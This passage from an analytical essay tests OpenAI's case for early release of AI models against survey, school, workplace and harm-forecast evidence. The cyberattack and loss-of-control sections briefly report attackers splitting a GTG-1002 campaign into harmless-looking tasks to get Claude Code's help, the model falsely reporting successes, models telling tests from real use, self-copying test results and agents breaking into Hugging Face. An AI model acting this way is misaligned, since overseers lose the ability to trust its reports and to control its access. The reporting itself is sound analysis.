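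Two features of the data make this doubtful. First, most of the people posting had changed: only 5,780 of the 24,647 users in the second period had also posted in the first. Second, the subject changed. Posts mentioning cheating fell from 1,569 to 138, while those mentioning exams fell only from 1,921 to 1,325, so cheating went from about 45% of this category to 9%. Suppose that 70% of cheating posts and 19% of exam posts were negative in both periods. The negative share of the category would then fall from 42% to 24%, as Tian and colleagues observed, without anybody changing their mind. The real percentages may well have been different, but the example shows that a shift in topic alone could produce the result. That shift could still be a sign of adaptation if people stopped discussing cheating because schools had dealt with it, but they may just have lost interest.

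### What specialists learned

Specialists as well as the public changed their minds about AI after ChatGPT came out, which weakens the argument that a good briefing from specialists would have served the public equally well. AI Impacts, a research group, periodically asks researchers who have published in leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its 2016 survey, their combined forecast gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the mid-2022 survey, which 738 researchers answered, and to 2047 in the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 answered.

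These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to automate every occupation fully, the combined forecast in the 2023 survey was 2116, although the two questions are very similar. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences and journals than the 2022 survey, so the respondents were not quite comparable. But the forecast for full automation moved in the same direction, from 2164 to 2116, which makes it more likely that researchers really had changed their views.

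Survey respondents seem to have changed their views on how fast AI would advance much more than their views on how dangerous it would be. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put a 5% probability on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad.

This helps OpenAI's argument, since the alternative it imagined was developing much stronger models in secret, and outside researchers could not have learned from models they knew nothing about. It gives less support to launching a consumer product, because a detailed technical paper, or access for a few hundred researchers, might have changed specialists' forecasts nearly as much. The surveys cannot separate the effect of using the models from the effect of reading about them.

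### Experiments on exposure and framing

Experiments supply the missing control group by giving an experience to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. They can show how that experience affects opinion, though usually only over a few minutes or weeks.

The study that most resembles discovering ChatGPT for the first time had no such control group. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, had ChatGPT answer questions from 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the manner of the original speakers. A representative sample of 948 British people then rated real and imitated answers without knowing that AI had written some of them.

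Participants found ChatGPT's imitations of answers given on television more convincing than the originals. When they saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations 0.66 standard deviations higher for authenticity, which is usually considered a medium effect. The differences for coherence and relevance were about twice as large. When participants compared a real and an imitated answer side by side, the advantage in authenticity shrank to 0.22 standard deviations. ChatGPT's greater coherence is not surprising, since the television speakers had no time to polish their answers.

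The researchers then revealed which answers came from ChatGPT and asked participants again for their views on AI. Over 90% did not change their views. Those who did tended to see a greater need for regulation, to realise that they knew less about AI than they had thought, and to view the use of AI in debates more favourably. Before the reveal, about as many participants supported strong regulation as opposed it. Since fewer than 95 of the 948 participants changed their views, support for regulation could have risen by at most about 10 percentage points, and probably by much less. Asking the same question twice can also prompt people to adjust their answers. The study is weak evidence that exposure to AI makes people want more regulation, and somewhat better evidence that a striking demonstration leaves most people's opinions unchanged.

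Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at MIT, studied hands-on use of ChatGPT in an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, mainly to measure its effect on productivity. They gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Concern and excitement about AI both rose temporarily among those who used it. Pew asks which of the two feelings is stronger, so its question may miss the reaction of someone who becomes both more worried and more excited.

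Critics of the response to ChatGPT had argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, the participants came from the United States and Britain. They read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

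This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It doesn't settle whether months of coverage would have the same effect as a few headlines, or whether officials with limited budgets neglect one danger when they take up another. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

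Warnings about present harms may also be better at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigns discuss jobs, relationships and mental health than when they discuss extinction. Some of the researchers work for an organisation that campaigns on AI, so they had a practical interest in the result, but their finding fits Hoes and Gilardi's. It also fits OpenAI's idea that people learn from living with AI systems, because a released model can give them concrete problems to worry about. Worrying about those problems could, however, leave people less prepared for dangers that current models do not yet pose.

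### GPT-5 and the danger of complacency

Early release could also make people less careful. If companies release a slightly better model every few months and nothing terrible happens, people may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. Society would then waste more of the time it has to prepare.

The best-known example is the reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 after years of anticipation. Many users found it disappointing. Within days David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had been wrong. The newsletter *Transformer* warned that people like Sacks might get a false sense of security. It said that GPT-4 and later models had made officials take AI seriously, and that GPT-5 might have undone much of that progress.

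Iterative deployment helps to explain the disappointment with GPT-5. OpenAI had released several intermediate models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, so GPT-5 was only a small step beyond what subscribers had been using. If the company had gone straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the improvement would have looked much larger. Casual users also find it hard to notice progress once a chatbot can answer their ordinary questions well. Many of the gains in reasoning were in mathematics and programming, where it takes some expertise to see the difference. The first version of ChatGPT amazed people partly because they had nothing to compare it with. The small steps that OpenAI recommends are therefore less disruptive but also less likely to alarm people.

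American public opinion shows little sign of complacency, however. Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 was released, and 52% were a year later. Concern among young adults continued to climb. Because the surveys were a year apart, they may have missed a dip in concern in the autumn of 2025, but any such dip had passed by the following June.

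Sacks's reaction is better evidence of complacency, though he may have welcomed a reason for a view he already held. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and published its own plan favouring rapid development two weeks before GPT-5 came out. The disappointing launch therefore cannot have caused this policy, though it gave opponents of regulation a useful argument.

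If AI became more dangerous between 2023 and 2026, the stable figures could also mean that public concern did not keep pace with the danger. Pew's question cannot show whether this happened, because someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would count as "more concerned" both times.

### Does wariness count as adaptation?

Worry about AI could contribute to two of the five parts of adaptation, though it is not one of them itself. It could protect people somewhat by making them more careful, or it could create political support for rules.

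Whether wariness protects people depends on how well they direct it. If an office worker who may receive deceptive messages written by AI phones the sender of every email to check, she will catch the criminals but get very little done, and she will probably give up within a week. If she checks only unexpected requests for money or passwords, she will be nearly as safe with little effort, but she has to understand which requests are risky as well as be worried about them.

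The Swiss results look more like general suspicion. In 2022 people already distinguished sensibly between uses, and were far more willing to let AI detect fake news than end a patient's therapy. After that, the share who found AI "definitely acceptable" fell for all seven decisions, although a chatbot's faults are weak evidence about, for instance, a system that calculates insurance premiums. University graduates also became no warier, which would be surprising if the change came mainly from better knowledge. A more favourable interpretation is that news reports about chatbots inventing facts may have taught people that AI systems in general can be confidently wrong, which is a good reason to want a human to check a diagnosis. The survey did not ask people for their reasons, so it is unclear how many had this in mind.

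The political benefit is easier to support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 AIMS survey and found that Americans who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. These are correlations from a single year, and people who favour regulation in general may also be quicker to see risks. Still, public worry is unlikely to have made regulation harder to pass.

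Greater wariness is therefore better seen as a possible cause of adaptation than as adaptation itself. It counts in OpenAI's favour only where it led people to act more sensibly or governments to make better rules, and wariness does not necessarily lead to either.

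## Records of use: how schools, employers and households adjusted

OpenAI's case for early release also assumes that people adapt by using AI. Records from schools, employers and households can partly test this, but most measure adoption (whether people use the technology) rather than adaptation (whether people and institutions cope with it). If every pupil in a school uses a chatbot, the school has adopted AI completely, but it has adapted only if pupils still learn to write and teachers can still tell what each pupil knows. Another school might adapt well with almost no adoption by banning chatbots and having pupils write essays in class.

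### New York City's schools

New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, within five weeks of its release. The district was worried about learning, safety and accuracy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Schools could request access to study the technology, and students could still use it on their own phones. Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT in December, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

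New York City reversed its policy on ChatGPT in schools in May 2023. David Banks, the schools chancellor, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential. *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) reports that he and his staff had seen teachers at a Queens middle school use ChatGPT to debate the ethics of AI and check the accuracy of its answers. This is close to what OpenAI intended, since officials revised a hasty judgement after seeing people use the product.

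New York City Public Schools took much longer to write rules. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that the district announced an AI policy lab in October 2023, but it published its first formal guidance only on 24 March 2026, almost 39 months after the block (New York City Public Schools, 2026). The guidance sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red. Teachers could use AI to brainstorm and draft routine messages, but not to grade, counsel or monitor behaviour. Most student use was yellow, meaning individual teachers decided whether to allow it. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) reports that an advisory council that included Google and OpenAI had helped to shape the draft.

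Many parents and teachers thought the guidance was far too permissive. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that his department had not grasped the depth of the opposition, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). The department received nearly 6,500 comments and postponed the final version, Chalkbeat reported. On 2 September 2026 the mayor announced much stricter rules for the coming school year, which New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out:

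- Up to grade 8, when pupils are about 13, students may not use software with generative AI, apart from some tools for pupils with disabilities and those learning English.
- High schools may apply to try one or more of five approved programs, but each student may take part in only one, typically for 15 to 45 minutes a week. Some career courses may also use AI under supervision.
- Every high school student must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its proper use.
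- Staff may plan lessons with AI but may not use it to grade work or make decisions about students.

Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads an education non-profit, called New York City's new school AI ban a "knee-jerk reaction", almost the words Banks had used about the first ban. He argued that richer children would learn to use AI at home while poorer ones would not, according to Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026). The city replied in effect that young children need to do the thinking themselves. Neither side could point to much local evidence. Officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

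Enforcing the rules was difficult too. The city said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs. Chalkbeat's *NYC's AI ban confusion* reports that the list included a chatbot the department had developed itself, and that several companies said they were on it by mistake. By early December the compulsory AI lessons had still not started. According to Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026), Google had refused to offer schools its search engine without AI, so the city found a way to block the AI features, though some parents said their children could still use them. Google was threatening to withdraw Search from schools that prohibited its AI.

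Most other suppliers did turn off their AI features, mainly because the city buys software only from companies that follow its data and security policies. Institutions seem to have coped best where they could use powers they already had, as the city and Italy's privacy regulator did.

The city's policy changes could be a sign of learning, since it makes sense to tighten a rule that has proved too loose. But the city may not learn much from the new policy about what works. Schools volunteer for the approved programs, so participating schools will probably have more enthusiastic teachers than the rest. The district plans only a limited evaluation, and its software review covers privacy and security but not whether the software helps pupils learn.

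### Policies and training elsewhere

RAND, an American research organisation, has surveyed teachers, principals and school districts since 2023. The figures below come from RAND, eSchool News (2026) and Banerji (2025).

| US schools | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers of English, mathematics and science using AI for their work | 25% (2023–24) | 53% (2025) |
| Principals reporting a policy or guidance on AI | 18% (2023–24) | 45% (2025) |
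| Districts that had trained teachers on AI | 23% (autumn 2023) | 48% (autumn 2024) |

eSchool News concludes that policy and training have not kept pace with use. That is true of students' training, which only 35% of district leaders reported in 2025. But the shares of teachers using AI and principals reporting a policy rose by almost the same amount, 28 and 27 percentage points. Schools were behind to begin with and stayed about as far behind, though the comparison is rough because the two questions went to different people.

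Students do not always know about their school's AI policy. In December 2025, only about a third of middle and high school students told RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework. The share of high school students who used AI for homework had risen from 49% to 63%, according to K-12 Dive.

Many school policies also leave the hardest decisions about AI to teachers. Britten (2026), in *Study*, classified the published policies of an unrepresentative sample of 122 American districts and schools. About 44% allowed AI only when the teacher permitted it, about a quarter restricted or banned it, and 31% had a fuller plan or actively encouraged it. Two thirds of the documents mainly addressed students, but most of the districts Britten worked with had faced greater risks from staff. Some staff had put identifiable records of pupils with special needs into AI tools.

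State governments have mostly offered advice. At least 37 states had official guidance by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026), but only 16% of the policies in Britten's sample referred to any. Ohio was apparently the first state to require every district to adopt a policy, with a deadline of July 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). In Washington, DC, 45% of the districts and charter school operators surveyed for OSSE's *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026) had written guidance for staff, and 34% had it for students.

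Universities started from a similar position. EDUCAUSE, an American association for university technology, found that the share of its respondents whose institution had an acceptable-use policy covering AI rose from 23% in 2024 to 39% in 2025. These figures don't measure how many teachers have redesigned their assessments, for instance by replacing a take-home essay with a supervised one. Redesigning assessments matters more than having a policy, because a rule against having a chatbot write an essay does little if the teacher can't tell when a student has broken it.

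### Cheating and learning

Nearly 60% of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that students at their school cheat with chatbots very or somewhat often (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*). That figure doesn't measure how many teenagers cheat, because the question was about other people, and a few well-known cheats could lead a whole class to answer yes. Students also disagree about what cheating is. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that only 45% of students in a RAND survey considered getting direct answers to homework from AI to be cheating.

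Students seem to have become more aware of a risk from AI without avoiding it. Education Week (2026) reports that the share of high school students who thought AI harms critical thinking rose from 55% to 65% during 2025, while more students used it for homework. Heather Schwartz of RAND warned that students' belief in this harm doesn't prove it exists.

Better evidence comes from an online mathematics platform that American schools and colleges use. Some of its practice problems are text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others rely on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests where they could not easily use AI. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who describe the study in a Stanford review, think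 students may have skipped some of the work and so learned less.

The graph problems serve as a control group, which the Swiss surveys lacked. Anything that affected both kinds of problem equally, such as the after-effects of the pandemic, cancels out when the two are compared. The comparison assumes that, without ChatGPT's release, performance on both kinds would have changed in the same way. But it is unusually direct evidence about the effect of the release, and it suggests that using ChatGPT left some students less able to do the work alone.

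In other, more encouraging studies, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to understand unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. In one of these studies, students who were better at asking questions and checking the answers gained the most. In another experiment, however, students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones with it but lost the advantage on a later essay without it. Walker and colleagues found 52 sound causal studies, mostly outside American schools, and none established whether gains last long term. The pattern fits the distinction between awareness and understanding, since students may need to know how to use a chatbot well before practice with it helps them.

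### One policy, seven models

New York's school district took almost 39 months to go from blocking ChatGPT to publishing formal guidance. In that time, OpenAI alone released at least seven leading models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. That is about one every five and a half months, not counting smaller updates. The district says it developed the guidance over about a year, and three of the seven models came out in that period.

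Both numbers somewhat overstate the problem, since a school does not need a new rule for each model. A ban on grading essays with AI applies equally to GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Rules tied to a particular form of the product become outdated sooner. In 2023 the city could block ChatGPT by adding one website to a list. By 2026 companies had built generative AI into search engines and reading programs, so the city had to identify where it was present before blocking it.

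### Employers

Employers also imposed early bans. Samsung allowed engineers in its semiconductor division to use ChatGPT in March 2023, and within weeks some had pasted confidential source code into it. The company banned such tools on its devices and internal networks in early May, and presented its own model, Gauss, that November. The American bank JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 and later gave about 200,000 employees access to an internal tool that runs on models from outside developers.

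Written rules on AI use came fairly quickly. Surveys by Littler, an employment law firm, found that the share of American employers with a policy on generative AI rose from about 10% in 2023 to 44% in 2024. From February 2025, the EU's AI Act required companies to make sure staff who operate AI systems know enough about them.

Samsung's leak is a good example of learning from use at fairly low stakes, and other companies could learn from it without leaking anything themselves. But large employers already had security departments and a strong financial reason to protect their secrets. They adapted faster than schools partly because the harm was familiar and fell on the company itself.

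### What the adoption figures measure

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write a job advertisement could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The share answering yes to the new question was 18% at first and 22% by July 2026.

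Measured with a consistent question, adoption rose by about a fifth in eight months. Joining the two series would make it appear to have more than doubled in under a year. If the adoption rate measured by the old question had grown as fast as the rate measured by the consistent one, it would have reached only about 12% by July 2026. The survey also counts a small shop and a large bank as one firm each, so it is a poor measure of the share of workers who use AI.

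Households took up AI much faster. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. These figures include people using it at work or school, and they count someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who relied on it for medical advice every day. They are strong evidence that people started using ChatGPT, but almost no evidence of how households adjusted to it.

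A 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, comes closer to measuring whether companies have changed how they work. In it, 37% of respondents said that AI had affected their company's profits at all, about the same share as a year earlier. Profit is an imperfect measure, since a company might use AI well and pass the savings on to customers. The survey also relies on what managers report. Still, the share would probably have risen if using AI more were enough to teach companies to use it well.

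### From chatbots to agents

By 2026 developers were selling agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for instance by running programs, changing files and sending messages. Experience with the chatbots of 2023 probably helps people use agents in some ways. People who have caught a chatbot inventing a source have reason to check an agent's report, and companies that learned to keep secrets out of ChatGPT know to ask where an agent sends their data.

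Other lessons from chatbots don't apply to agents. A chatbot user can read an answer before deciding whether to act on it, but an agent may have deleted a file before anyone checks. Samsung's ban dealt with what employees paste into a tool, whereas an agent may open confidential files itself. Employers therefore have to decide which accounts an agent can enter, record what it does and be able to stop it. School rules about citing a chatbot in an essay are not much help when an agent can log in and complete an online assignment.

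Comparing organisations that adopted chatbots early with those that did not would be a fairer test of whether the practice helped. But early adopters probably also had better technical staff, so fewer accidents with agents would not prove that using chatbots had prepared them. New York's experience gives some reason to doubt that it would. The city struggled even when the same kind of AI moved from a chatbot on its own website to a search engine, a much smaller change than the move to agents.

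## Forecasts against outcomes: the harms that drove policy

OpenAI's case for early release assumed that the models of 2023 could do little serious damage and that people would discover the real dangers by using them. Comparing the harms officials feared that year with those that occurred tests both assumptions. The comparison also matters because the new rules and institutes are likely to protect people best from the dangers their creators had in mind.

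### What officials feared in 2023

Most of the fears behind the policies of 2023 appear in three documents: the transcript of the May Senate hearing, Biden's October executive order and the November Bletchley declaration.

Senators and witnesses at the hearing kept returning to elections. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records Altman calling models' ability to manipulate and persuade people "one of my areas of greatest concern". Senator Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Others raised fraud with cloned voices, bad medical advice and software agents with internet access. When a senator asked which abilities should require a model to be licensed, Altman suggested influencing people's beliefs and helping to create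 new biological agents. He described his worst fear much more vaguely, saying the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", a remark that CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* also reported.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers. Its definition of the most dangerous models concentrates on three abilities: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) raises similar concerns, especially about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also mentions disinformation and loss of control, but not job losses.

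These documents briefly mention self-harm and nonconsensual sexual images. Marcus told the senators that a chatbot seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide, and Senator Chris Coons said that generative AI could encourage "self-destructive behaviors". The order required officials to report on ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of real people without their consent, but this was one item in a list about synthetic content, while biological and similar weapons had their own section.

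### Why such forecasts are hard to score

Somebody may have prevented a feared harm that did not appear, so its absence does not prove that the forecast was a false alarm. Meta estimated that its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the main American candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Some of those pictures might have deceived voters. But many would have been jokes, and anyone determined to make a fake could use another generator, so the refusals probably explain only part of why the feared harm did not appear. The executive order explains even less about the absence of feared harms after January 2025, when it was revoked.

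A forecast that seems wrong may also just be early. A fear of AI-run cyberattacks, for example, would have looked exaggerated at the end of 2024 and fairly accurate a year later. Few people at the hearing gave dates, which makes their predictions hard to refute. Marcus said AI systems might become much better at improving themselves in two years or in twenty.

Finally, nobody sees every case:

known cases = actual cases × share that somebody detects and attributes to AI

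If the number of cases of harm from AI doubles while the share that becomes known halves, the number of known cases stays the same. The number of known cases can also rise because people have started looking for them. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but those totals don't show how much of the crime involved AI.

Detection is a problem in the laboratory too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A developer might therefore fail to notice a model's dangerous ability before release.

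### Elections and persuasion

More people could vote in 2024 than in any earlier year, so it was a good test of the fear that AI would deceive voters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, using a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*. In 39 of the cases, nobody had tried to deceive anyone. A candidate might have used AI to translate a speech, for example. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that in the deceptive cases, someone could have made a similar fake cheaply without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impressionist.

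Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no sign that these had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the main elections of 2024.

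All three studies have limits. Meta could count only what its fact-checkers had examined, and it had an interest in a reassuring answer. The Turing researchers said they lacked data on how fakes affect voters' behaviour, which partly explains why they found no effect. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is less vulnerable to missing data because it doesn't depend on finding every fake. If simple editing without AI works nearly as well, AI adds little even when it goes undetected. They also argued that the demand for false stories matters more than the supply, since people mostly share the ones that suit what they already believe.

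Some deception did occur. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI copy of Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled within weeks that existing law on automated calls covered AI voices, and later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Marcus had also predicted that fakes would make it easier to deny real evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd welcoming Kamala Harris was AI-generated.

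Early release may have limited the harm by teaching voters to distrust fakes, but the fact that few fakes spread is only weak evidence of this. Altman had told the senators that people soon learned to distrust edited photographs after Photoshop appeared, and that they would have to do something similar with AI. If voters had learned this by 2024, many fakes would probably have circulated without fooling many people, but the researchers found that few had spread at all.

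The fear that AI would persuade people has held up better than the fear of fake pictures. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the more persuasive versions also made more false claims. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

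People in these experiments have already agreed to take part, whereas a campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of 5 in every 100 people who discuss politics with it. If only 1 voter in 100 does so, it changes 5 votes in 10,000, which would decide only a very close election. If half of all voters regularly asked the same chatbot about politics, it could change 250 in 10,000. The danger therefore depends on how many people rely on AI for political advice as well as on how persuasive it is. Bengio and colleagues found that by late 2025, real-world manipulation with AI had been documented but was not yet widespread.

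### Biological weapons

The main fear about biology was that AI would help untrained people do what only specialists can do now. Researchers call this help "uplift," meaning how much better a person does a task with AI than without it.

Early studies found little uplift. In January 2024 RAND published an exercise in which small teams wrote plans for a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others using only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The same month OpenAI reported an experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI considered these differences too small to be conclusive.

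Models then improved quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Biologists with doctorates scored about 38% on the institute's open-ended questions. Models overtook them in early 2024 and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher than the biologists, or roughly 61%. In late 2024, models also began to write workable instructions for laboratory experiments.

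In another of the institute's studies, people without scientific training wrote instructions for an experiment. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. The effect is large, and the odds ratio's confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 makes it unlikely to be due to chance.

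But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices in two groups of nearly equal size attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. AI help did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. In the group with access to language models, 5.2% (4 people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (5 people) in the group with only the internet.

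The trial is weaker evidence against smaller effects. So few people finished that one more or one fewer success would have changed the comparison. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

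Developers have become more cautious. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help novices make such weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with *novel* chemical or biological weapons.

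These findings are compatible with the trial. A developer that cannot rule out a danger has good reason to take precautions, but it has not shown that the danger exists. Helping a well-funded group also differs from helping a beginner, because the group may already have the equipment and practical skill that the novices lacked. No publicly known biological attack has been traced to AI, but such attacks are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even if AI had made them considerably easier.

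### Cyberattack and loss of control

The evidence on cyberattack has changed most since 2023. At the start of 2024, models completed just over 10% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which a person with less than a year's experience can do. By 2025 they completed half. That year the institute also tested the first model able to complete expert tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

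In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to four governments were using language models, mostly to translate documents, look up public information and correct code. OpenAI said its models gave the hackers only limited, incremental help.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a much more serious case. A group it labelled GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The model also falsely reported successes, so the attackers had to check its results. Some outside security experts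 complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to verify this account.

Controlled tests provide similar evidence. The UK institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take control, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. No staff were defending the network, so the result shows what a model can do against a weakly defended target. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, the first time it had done so for one of its own models, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

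The same abilities help defenders, because a company can use an AI agent to repair flaws in its own products. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, but they think it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

The executive order had described this danger two years before GTG-1002, so the warning was accurate and gave officials time to act. But the United States rescinded the order, one of its responses to the warning, eight months before Anthropic discovered the campaign.

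Loss of control has also come closer to happening, though it started out more remote than the other harms. Models' success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether they can copy themselves to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These were simplified tasks that researchers had asked the models to do, and the institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. In 2026 developers' own agents did act outside their instructions, most seriously in July, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents still fall far short of the scenario that worried people most, in which nobody can regain control.

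### Jobs

Blumenthal feared that AI would displace millions of workers. Altman replied that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", though he expected it to automate some jobs entirely and create better ones. Marcus thought that AI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs but that nobody knew when.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied about 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours through the end of 2024. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still saw no effect on overall employment, but they did see some signs of falling demand for people starting out in exposed occupations such as writing.

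The most discussed evidence of such a fall comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, which uses payroll records from American employers. It reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In the August 2026 update, the gap had grown to 19%. That figure should be read with caution, since the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

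The 19% gap measures these young people's employment relative to that of their peers, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment among their peers had grown by 10%, for instance, a fall of about 11% in the exposed occupations would produce that gap. Employers can also widen the gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

Several other causes are possible. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. A tax change that year also made it more expensive for companies to employ software developers in the United States. The Stanford economists try to account for these causes by comparing different jobs within the same company. This removes influences common to the whole company, but it doesn't remove the effect of higher interest rates if companies responded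 by cutting junior programmers in particular.

A study of graduates by Wu, however, found no effect. The two results may not conflict, because graduates are a different group from young workers in exposed occupations, and somebody who fails to become a programmer may find other work. The effect may also have been too small for Wu's study to detect. For now, AI seems to have made it harder to start a career in a few occupations, but not to have caused the mass unemployment that Blumenthal described.

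### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

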